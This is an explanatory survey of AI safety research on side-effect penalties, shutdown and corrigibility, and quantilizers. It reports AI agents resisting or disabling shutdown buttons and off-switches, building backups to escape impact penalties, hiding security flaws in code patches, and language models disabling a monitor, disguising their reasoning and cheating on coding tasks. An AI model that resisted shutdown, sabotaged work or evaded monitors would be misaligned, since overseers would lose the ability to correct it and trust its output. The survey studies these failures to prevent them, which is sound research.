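In 2018 low impact became a topic in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, all at the AI company DeepMind, gave their agent this reward at each step:

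*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the agent has produced, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* departs from *s*′, and *β* is the weight. Because the formula separates the baseline from the distance measure, they could test each separately. They used gridworlds, simulated boards on which the agent moves one square at a time.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it leads the agent to interfere with changes it didn't cause. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The customer eating the sushi would be irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

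An inaction baseline avoids this by using the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. But it gives the agent a reason to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt. Arbital gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then acts to keep the death rate where it was.

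Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent then incurs a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, and it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To detect delayed effects, a simulation runs both cases forward with the agent doing nothing further.

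Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that even this baseline has problems. Some offsetting is good. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless somebody closes the door. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Doing nothing also isn't always safe. For an agent driving a car, the inaction baseline is a crash, so, as Krakovna and colleagues note, the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

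For the distance *d*, an obvious candidate is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let Reach(*s*; *x*) be the probability that an agent in state *s* can get to state *x* if it tries its best. (Their general version also discounts states that take longer to reach.) Relative reachability is the average loss over all states *x* in the set *S*:

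*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(Reach(*s*′; *x*) − Reach(*s*; *x*), 0)

A board with two rows and four columns shows how this works. The agent starts in the top left corner with a box directly to its right, and its goal is the third square of the top row. The agent can push the box by walking into it if the square on the far side of the box is free, but it can't pull the box.

The box can't leave the top row because the agent can't get above it to push it down. The box therefore has four possible positions, and the agent has seven for each of them, which makes 28 states. The agent can reach all 28 from the start because it can walk along the bottom row to either side of the box.

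The direct route is two steps to the right. The first step pushes the box into the third column, but the agent could still walk round and push it back, so all 28 states are still reachable. The second step pushes the box into the top right corner, where it is stuck for good. Only 7 of the 28 states remain reachable, so *d* = 21/28 = 0.75. The detour (down, right, right, up) takes four steps and does not move the box, so *d* = 0.

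Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.1 for each step and incurs the penalty once, on arrival. Its total reward is 0.8 − 0.75*β* on the direct route and 0.6 on the detour, so it takes the detour if *β* is more than about 0.27.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test, in which the agent could push a box into a corner or take a slightly longer path and push it somewhere recoverable. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes with each of 20 random seeds, and scored the results from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired one. With every baseline, relative reachability scored close to 1, while the simpler measure scored 0 because any push made the exact starting state unreachable. In the sushi and vase worlds, relative reachability failed with the baselines described above but did well with the stepwise one. For these experiments, Krakovna and colleagues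 tried eight values of the weight *β*, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent. The results therefore show that a good weight exists, but not that designers could find it without already knowing which side effects to look for.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes giving an agent a set of auxiliary rewards and penalising it for changing its ability to collect them. Designers who give an agent the wrong reward can correct it later, unless the agent has already destroyed something the right reward depends on. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment, for example, a new reward cannot repair the damage. Nobody knows the right reward in advance, but broken equipment hinders most goals a factory might have, so the penalty is based on the auxiliary rewards instead.

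Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total amount of auxiliary reward *i* that the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Doing nothing is written ∅. The agent's reward under attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is

*R*AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals on the board with the box: getting the box into the top left corner and standing in the bottom right corner. Each is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if not, ignoring that the run ends at the goal. Before the second push, both are achievable and the denominator is 2. The push makes the first goal impossible but doesn't affect the second, so the penalty is *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.67, the default value Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.34, more than the 0.2 the agent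 saves by taking the direct route.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that is about to be switched off could achieve far more by preventing the shutdown. If the formula penalised only losses, the agent could disable its off-switch without penalty. AUP is therefore also relevant to corrigibility, an agent's readiness to accept correction, although it was designed to limit side effects.

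They tested it on five gridworlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a human, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt and stopping a pallet on its way to a human. An ordinary learner failed the first three. An AUP agent with a perfect model of its world passed all five. Changing one design choice at a time brought back particular failures:

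- With the starting state as baseline, the agent stopped the pallet.
- With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back.
- With a penalty on losses alone, it disabled the off-switch.

Relative reachability, in its original form, failed the vase and off-switch tests. But Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used their baseline and penalised gains in reachability as well as losses. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for those two design choices than for attainable utility itself.

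Surprisingly, random auxiliary rewards worked, and five were enough in the crate world. The agent needed no information about what its designers wanted. But on a board with one crate and a few dozen states, almost any random reward depends on where the crate is, so larger worlds were a more serious test.

### SafeLife and the timid agent

SafeLife is a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Its levels have billions of possible states, and an agent can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which introduced the tasks, judged that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

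Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, scaled up AUP the following year. They used a single auxiliary reward, produced by a neural network that had learned to compress each view of the board into one number. The agent earned its task reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and a hidden score recorded how much it disturbed green cells. For comparison, they used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to train agents on the task reward alone. Most agents trained for five million steps.

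| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |

A cruder penalty, which applied to any cell that differed from its starting value, led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the still tasks. But it reduced the agent's reward, and in tasks where new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward.

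These are good results for a method that had only worked on tiny boards, though they are less stable than they appear in the table. The researchers tested the agents in the same eight environments used for training. In separate runs on the first task, AUP had just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28%. Side effects also tended to rise with the number of training environments. Extra auxiliary rewards had helped on the small boards, but here four or eight did worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

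Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made it stop moving. In the small gridworlds, we can calculate the exact weight above which the agent won't finish its task. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can't collect any more auxiliary reward. Every *Q*ᵢ therefore falls to zero, and the fraction in the AUP formula equals 1. Finishing the task is then worth 1 − *λ*, which is negative when *λ* is above 1, so the agent never finishes.

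Lindner and colleagues explain why adjusting the penalty's weight may not be enough. In a chaotic environment almost any action changes a great deal, so a weight high enough to prevent harm also prevents ordinary movement. A larger change can also be less harmful than a smaller one. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that yields a little toxic waste over one that yields a larger mass of harmless gas. The designers could add auxiliary rewards that distinguish toxic waste from harmless gas, but they would then be listing what they care about, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

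### Subagents that escape the penalty

Arbital describes a failure that needs two agents, and credits Armstrong with noticing it. If either agent does nothing, the other will take over the whole task. Each therefore calculates that its own impact is almost zero, because its inaction would change almost nothing, but their combined impact may be very large. A single agent could cause this by building its own backup.

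The stepwise baseline doesn't obviously help. Once the backup exists, it keeps working even if the first agent does nothing, so its effects appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The penalty might apply to building the backup, if doing so changes what the agent could achieve, but after that it covers only what the agent does itself. None of the gridworlds above let the agent build anything like a backup, so they don't test for this problem.

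Armstrong and Levinstein also worried about self-modification. The agent calculates the penalty using its own probability estimates, so if it changed how it makes those estimates, the meaning of a badly written penalty might change too. They gave an argument that an agent committed to low impact would preserve that commitment in its successors, but did not find it fully reassuring.

### Language-model agents

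Turner later collected both AUP papers in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), together with his theorems on power-seeking. AUP in its original form is hard to apply to a language model that writes code or sends email, because nobody can calculate how well such an agent could pursue thirty other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of the penalty and replace what goes into it. Several overseers, typically weaker models, each give an action *a* a score *q*ᵢ(*a*). The penalty is the total distance from their scores for a cautious default action *a*₀:

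Δ(*a*) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|

The agent takes the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) − *λ*Δ(*a*), where *U* is its own estimate of usefulness. The absolute value in Δ protected the off-switch in AUP, but here it penalises an action that every overseer considers safer than the default as heavily as one they consider more dangerous by the same amount.

Their main contribution is a rule for setting *λ*. The designers choose a tolerable rate of harm *α*. After each action the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

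new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(ℓ − *α*)

Here *η* is a step size. The weight jumps after a harmful action and drifts down after harmless ones. If *λ* reaches some level *λ*max, the agent always takes the default, which by assumption does no harm, so *λ* can never climb more than one step beyond that level. Adding up all the updates then shows that after *n* actions, starting from a weight *λ*₀,

average loss ≤ *α* + ((*λ*max − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1)/*n*

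The last term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations, and it largely removes the old difficulty of finding a safe weight by trial and error. But the agent has to do some harm while the weight adjusts, and somebody has to observe that harm.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal patch, a medium one and a thorough one. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The minimal patch served as the default.

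Always choosing the thorough patch solved 29.0% of the issues but deployed a sabotaged patch in 55.0% of cases. Always choosing the minimal patch solved 12.0% with no sabotage. With a target of 5%, the method solved 14.3% of the issues and deployed sabotaged patches in 5.0% of cases. With a target of 25%, it solved 19.7% and deployed sabotaged patches in 21.0% of cases.

The match between target and result is less impressive than it looks, because the system learned after every choice whether the patch was sabotaged. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the overseers scored at random. The share of issues solved is a better test of what the overseers contributed. Ignoring them and picking the thorough patch for a random 9.1% of issues and the minimal patch for the rest would also deploy about 5.0% sabotaged patches, and would solve about 13.5% of the issues. The overseers' advantage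 over this random baseline is roughly two issues out of 300, and between one and four at the other targets. The method did adapt well when the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. It stayed within about two percentage points of its target, while an adjustable majority vote overshot badly.

The overseers seem to have been more useful in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which unethical choices are labelled. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, an unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and scored 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the score was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the score was 39.5, not far above the 35.0 of an agent that always made the safest choice.

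Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method that controls a long-run rate is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, which Armstrong had in mind in 2012. The method also still needs a harmless default action, so the baseline problem remains.

Other work on language-model agents drops the general measure of impact and labels the agent's tools instead. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, cite relative reachability as a forerunner. They label every tool in a simulated office by whether it computes, reads, writes or does something irreversible, such as sending an email, and the agent must ask the user before any irreversible call. Armstrong had wanted to avoid listing harms because a superintelligent AI could cause too many kinds, but a list is practical for an office assistant with 18 tools. Training a small model on such examples raised its task success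 from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 52% to 81% on a held-out set with unfamiliar ones. But the model only partly learned to ask first with new tools, because it had tended to associate asking with the names of the tools it was trained on.

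## Agents indifferent to being shut down

Attainable utility preservation kept an agent from disabling its off-switch, but only as a by-product of limiting its impact. Older work addresses shutdown directly by trying to design an agent that neither gains nor loses when somebody turns it off.

Suppose an agent expects to make ten paperclips if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that its operators will press its shutdown button. Its utility function gives shutdown a fixed value *c*. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × *c*. It could instead use one paperclip's worth of wire either to jam the button, which guarantees it nine paperclips, or to build a rod that presses the button, which guarantees it *c*. Jamming is best if *c* is below 8, and pressing is best if *c* is above 10.

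In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues proved that this holds generally. An agent that can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed will give up some utility to make a press less likely if the value of shutdown is low enough, or more likely if the value is high enough. An agent that wants to shut down but can't reach its own button might do something terrible to get its operators to press it.

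In the paperclip example, any value of shutdown between 8 and 10 is safe. That range shrinks as jamming takes fewer resources. If a delivery of wire lets the agent make a hundred paperclips, a shutdown value of 9 becomes far too low, so the value has to change with the agent's prospects.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to being shut down. He imagined an AI wired to explosives and a person holding the detonator, ready to destroy it at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. But if it valued the explosion as highly as a successful betrayal, seizing the detonator would be an extra step that brought no benefit and could go wrong. The AI would probably skip it, and the person could still blow it up.

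The method changes the AI's utility function *u* around one random event *X*, which comes out as either 1 or 0. The designers arrange for the explosives to go off if it comes out as 1. For each possible history up to that moment, let *U*₁ be the AI's expected utility if *X* = 1 and *U*₀ its expected utility if *X* = 0. The new utility function is

*v* = *u* − *U*₁ + *U*₀ if *X* = 1

*v* = *u* if *X* = 0

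Suppose the AI expects ten paperclips if there is no explosion, so *U*₀ = 10. An explosion would leave either one or three paperclips intact, with equal probability, so *U*₁ = 2. The correction is *U*₀ − *U*₁ = 8, which makes the two possible explosions worth 9 and 11. Their average is 10, the same as no explosion. If the AI comes to expect a hundred paperclips without an explosion, the correction rises to 98. The AI never gains by changing the odds of an explosion, and the designers don't need to know what it wants or what would count as a betrayal.

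Armstrong wanted *X* to be something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability would stay fixed. He warned that the correction would require dividing zero by zero if the AI learned in advance that one outcome was impossible. A person's decision to press a button is much easier to predict and influence than a quantum measurement. He expected a self-improving AI to keep the correction in most cases, since it would have no reason to drop it. But he thought the AI might undermine the correction in other ways, for example by raising the value of betrayal in worlds where *X* never happens.

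### The requirements for a shutdown button

Armstrong was also one of the four authors of *Corrigibility*, with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked whether indifference would work for an ordinary shutdown button. Their broad definition of a corrigible agent is one that tolerates or assists correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. For the button alone, they set five requirements:

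1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues rejected the obvious approach of adding penalties for blocking the button, deceiving the programmers and so on, because the agent would still have a reason to search for methods that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

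Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action *a*, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. The programmers have written two utility functions, *N* for normal operation and *S* for shutting down properly. The agent's utility is

*U* = *N* if nobody presses the button

*U* = *S* + *f*(*a*) if somebody does

with the correction

*f*(*a*) = E(*N* | no press, *a*) − E(*S* | press, *a*)

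This meets the first requirement. *f*(*a*) is already fixed when somebody presses the button, so the agent can then improve its score only by doing well on *S*, which means shutting down. The correction also makes the agent's expected utility equal E(*N* | no press, *a*) whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent in the opening example would not give up even one paperclip to jam the button or to press it.

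However, *S* no longer affects the agent's choice of first action. The agent maximises E(*N* | no press, *a*), so it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues showed that this leads to two failures.

The first concerns subagents. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, with these invented numbers. If the software includes a stop command, *N* is 9.9, because the command takes a little effort to write, and *S* is 0, because pressing the button does no harm. If the software has no stop command, *N* is 10, but *S* is −1,000, because the machines would keep running after the button is pressed. The correction is then 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the agent's utility after a press is 1,010 − 1,000 = 10. With the command, its utility is 9.9 whether or not the button is pressed. The agent leaves the command out because the correction fully offsets the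 harm. For the same reason, it would make no effort to keep its own button working.

In the second failure, the agent's normal utility, *N*, is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E(*N* | no press) is 10, and the agent builds the arm. It behaves as if arranging to shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news. An agent without access to its button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people would shut it down.

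Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable. If the agent compared a press after tails with the same tails and no press, instead of with the average unpressed world, it would gain nothing from the arm. They were less hopeful about subagents, because an agent that acts exactly like a maximiser of *N* until somebody presses the button cannot also spend effort preparing for a press. The fourth and fifth requirements therefore conflict, and it is unclear how much effort the agent should spend on preparation. Designers also can't tell it to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, because it might use vast resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

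Soares and colleagues formalised a design and showed in the same paper that it failed. The paper still became the starting point for later work, mainly because researchers could test proposals against its specific requirements. The model was also exact enough for them to see which assumptions to question. The agent that failed was certain of its utility function, assigned a utility to every outcome and was compensated for any utility it would lose by being shut down. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation altogether, and some later researchers tried that.

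### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) dropped the assumption that the agent knows what it should maximise. The robot's objective is to maximise a human's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is. It is considering an action worth *U*ₐ to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

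Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 2. But a rational human who knows the action's value will allow it only if it is good, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does not disable its off-switch because a press would tell it that the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

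If the human makes mistakes, the robot's incentive to wait depends on how uncertain it is. With a mistake rate of *e*, waiting in this example is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot waits only if *e* is below 40%. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, it would wait only if *e* were below 1%. People would sometimes want a robot not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident will also deny its operators the chance to switch it off.

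Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely uncertain, because that makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

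The main objection is that the robot must already be trying to maximise the human's utility, and nobody knows how to ensure that. Soares and colleagues had anticipated this problem with the example of an agent that is supposed to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" but is uncertain what provides it. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would also resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether internal satisfaction is the right goal.

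Later papers made the game more precise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and however the human's mistakes are distributed. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this analysis models an irrational human as somebody who minimises their own utility. Their robot instead learns from the human's choices and gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying it. This addresses the robot's incentive to finish the task before shutting down. But the warning about pursuing shutdown regardless of the harm seems to apply, since even a tiny increase in the chance of obeying would outweigh everything else.

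### Preferences between trajectories of equal length

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, then at Oxford, presented the shutdown problem as an engineering puzzle for decision theorists. He used weaker-looking assumptions to prove theorems similar to those of Soares and colleagues. An agent that is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one will prefer the long one if it improves even slightly. Designers would have to keep the two exactly balanced, as Armstrong's correction tries to do.

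The theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that any lack of preference disappears once one option improves. Human preferences are often incomplete. Somebody might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, despite preferring mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent whose preferences are incomplete in this way. It can prefer one trajectory (a possible life of the agent) to another of the same length, but never to one of a different length, however good or bad they are. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

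In the real world an agent can rarely be sure how long it will run. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, an agent with such preferences will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The agent in the earlier example could jam its button by giving up one paperclip. It would then have one paperclip fewer whether its life turned out short or long. The only benefit of jamming is that a long life becomes more likely, which the agent ignores, so it doesn't jam the button. This works even if the agent cares only about paperclips, but it only rules out resistance that requires the agent to give something up.

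Thornley offers this as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to train an agent that does what people want or one that reliably dislikes resisting shutdown. Both depend on complicated human judgements. For example, manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. Choosing at random between lives of different lengths is much simpler, so it should be easier to train.

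A standard worry about incomplete preferences is that people can exploit them. The ice-cream buyer might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. An agent that foresaw such losses might complete its own preferences to prevent them. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid these losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

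Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the training method in gridworlds. In one of them, a run ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. Coins worth 1, 2 and 3 lie on the board, and the agent can reach the most valuable one only in a long run. The agent plays the same board many times and cannot remember which lengths it chose before. In run number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

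*λ*^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1, *n* is the number of earlier runs of the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. With *λ* = 0.9, if an agent's first run was short, its second reward is multiplied by about 0.95 if it chooses a short run again and by about 1.05 if it chooses a long one. The agent can't remember its first run, so its best strategy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible in either case.

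Thornley and colleagues proved that this is true of every optimal policy, and their agents came close to it in practice. They took only slightly longer than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to agents built on neural networks, including language models, in *Towards shutdownable agents: Generalizing stochastic choice in RL agents and LLMs*.

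These experiments show that agents can be trained to make the random choice, but they don't test whether the agents resist shutdown. Half the time, a successful agent presses the button that delays its own shutdown. Thornley and colleagues say a deployed agent would behave differently because it would never be certain how long it would live, so the safety claim rests on the theory. The theory also leaves out some of what corrigibility originally covered, such as repairing safety measures and building only corrigible subagents.

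Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticizes how much the agent gives up. It presses the button only half the time, even when pressing it would let the agent collect a thousand times as many coins. The experiments' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that ran for the same length of time. Thorstad is right about the measure, and Thornley and colleagues chose it for this reason. But they are trying to avoid an agent that would extend its own life for enough coins, so much of the loss seems inevitable.

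### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes a different objection to Thornley's proposal. An agent that ignores how likely it is to run for each length of time will plan for surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain, even when the chance is tiny. Hudson's own method turns nearly any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates, with shutdown as a special case.

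It begins by giving the agent a free way to refuse any update. This sounds like the opposite of what designers want, but it means that the agent no longer has a reason to pay for other ways of preventing updates, such as disabling a button. The designers then replace the goal. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) be the total reward that the agent would expect under its old goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and refused any update. The new reward is

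*R*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + *δ* if the agent accepts updates

and the same without the small bonus *δ* if it refuses them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before the action takes effect, and cares only about the current reward. It therefore has no stake in what its goal will be later.

In Hudson's main example, an agent is heading for a target and has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off to the side disables the tile. Suppose that the target is worth 10, the chance of a request is one half, the detour to the button costs 1, and *δ* is 0.1:

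| Choice | Value under the old goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the tile first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the old goal, the agent refuses shutdown. If the designers only forbid refusal, it takes the detour, because 9 is more than 5. Under the new goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts any shutdown request on the way.

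Hudson proved that the method does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update, and that no other corrigible goal performs better. It meets the first three of the 2015 requirements and the fifth. An extended version also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of its subagents, and adds a large penalty for creating subagents that are not corrigible. But somebody has to list the actions that create such subagents, and Hudson doesn't attempt a complete list. The penalty brings back part of the approach that Soares and colleagues rejected, although being able to refuse updates freely removes much of the agent's incentive to evade it.

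The design also resembles utility indifference. The agent evaluates its actions as if it would refuse every update, so it has little reason to prepare for a shutdown that it will accept. Hudson suggests including the harm from an abrupt shutdown in the original goal, but it's unclear how that would help if the agent calculates its reward as if the shutdown won't happen.

In a gridworld test, the agent had to disable an unauthorised source of shutdown signals and leave an authorised one working. Agents trained with the transformation usually did so, while agents trained in other ways, including some that received extra rewards for updates, almost never did. Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models received coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a warning that a monitor would read their reasoning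 and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1.0% with the transformed one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, which is consistent with the method because it does not change the original goal. This shows that these models can follow a description of a corrigible goal. Training a language model to have one is a harder test, which Hudson leaves for future work.

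### Challenges to the framing

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses deliberately making an agent want to shut down, which all the proposals above try to avoid. An AI whose primary goal is to be off would work normally while it was too weak to switch itself off, and would shut down once it became capable enough, as a safety valve opens at a certain pressure. The idea resembles the LessWrong proposal to distract an over-capable AI with a carving on Mount Everest, and it has a similar weakness. Conitzer points out that the AI might make major changes to the world to ensure that its shutdown succeeded. Thornley and colleagues add that it might misbehave on purpose, or try to ensure that nobody could ever turn it back on.

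Thorstad questions whether the problem is as hard as this literature assumes. He focuses on its use as a reply to people who say we could simply turn off an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. He objects, as he does with power-seeking, that a reason to keep running need not determine what an agent does. He adds that a catastrophe would itself hinder many of the goals an agent might have.

He also argues that Thornley's theorem ignores how a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog wants to eat disgusting things off the pavement, but drops them when told to. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. An urgent request is evidence that something is about to go badly wrong, and an agent that cares at all about what people want has a further reason to comply.

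This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the theorems alone that advanced AI will resist shutdown. It is less effective against the designs, which are meant for agents whose training has gone wrong. A pure paperclip maximiser might learn from a request to stop that people are worried about themselves, but that gives it no reason to make fewer paperclips. Thorstad would answer that training is unlikely to produce anything so indifferent to people, and that designers shouldn't accept a large loss of performance to guard against it without better evidence. In recent tests, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models usually stop when told to, but none does so every time, even when it can verify that the request is genuine.

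## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better actions

Jessica Taylor defined the quantilizer in 2015 to make problems less likely by limiting how hard an agent searches for a high score. A shutdown button, by contrast, helps only if somebody notices a problem in time to press it. Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer has an exact rule for choosing among the acceptable actions, so Taylor could prove a limit on the harm it does.

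### The definition and the cost bound

A quantilizer needs a utility function *U*, which may be a flawed proxy, and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. It also needs a base distribution *γ*, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a person, would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and works down from the top until it has covered a fraction *q* of the base distribution's probability. It then draws one of these actions at random:

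P(*a*) = *γ*(*a*)/*q* if *a* is in the top fraction *q*

P(*a*) = 0 otherwise

An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

Dividing by *q* means that no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Now let *c*(*a*) be any harm that *U* leaves out, measured as a cost of zero or more. The quantilizer's expected cost is

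Σ P(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *γ*(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

The sum on the right is the expected cost of following the base distribution. If a human trader would crash the market on one day in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that trader would do so on at most one day in 100,000. This holds even if the designers never thought of market crashes.

Taylor also proved that no other rule can score higher under the same limit. Suppose the designers want the expected cost to be at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost function is. The cost function could put all the harm on any single action, so the rule can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The rule scores highest by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this allows and the rest none, which is what a quantilizer does.

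### A thousand actions

Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, all equally likely under the base distribution, with scores spaced evenly from 0.001 to 1. Every score is accurate except the highest, which belongs to a catastrophic action with 5 units of hidden harm.

| Agent | Chance of catastrophe | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (*q* = 1) | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
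| 0.01-quantilizer | 10% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
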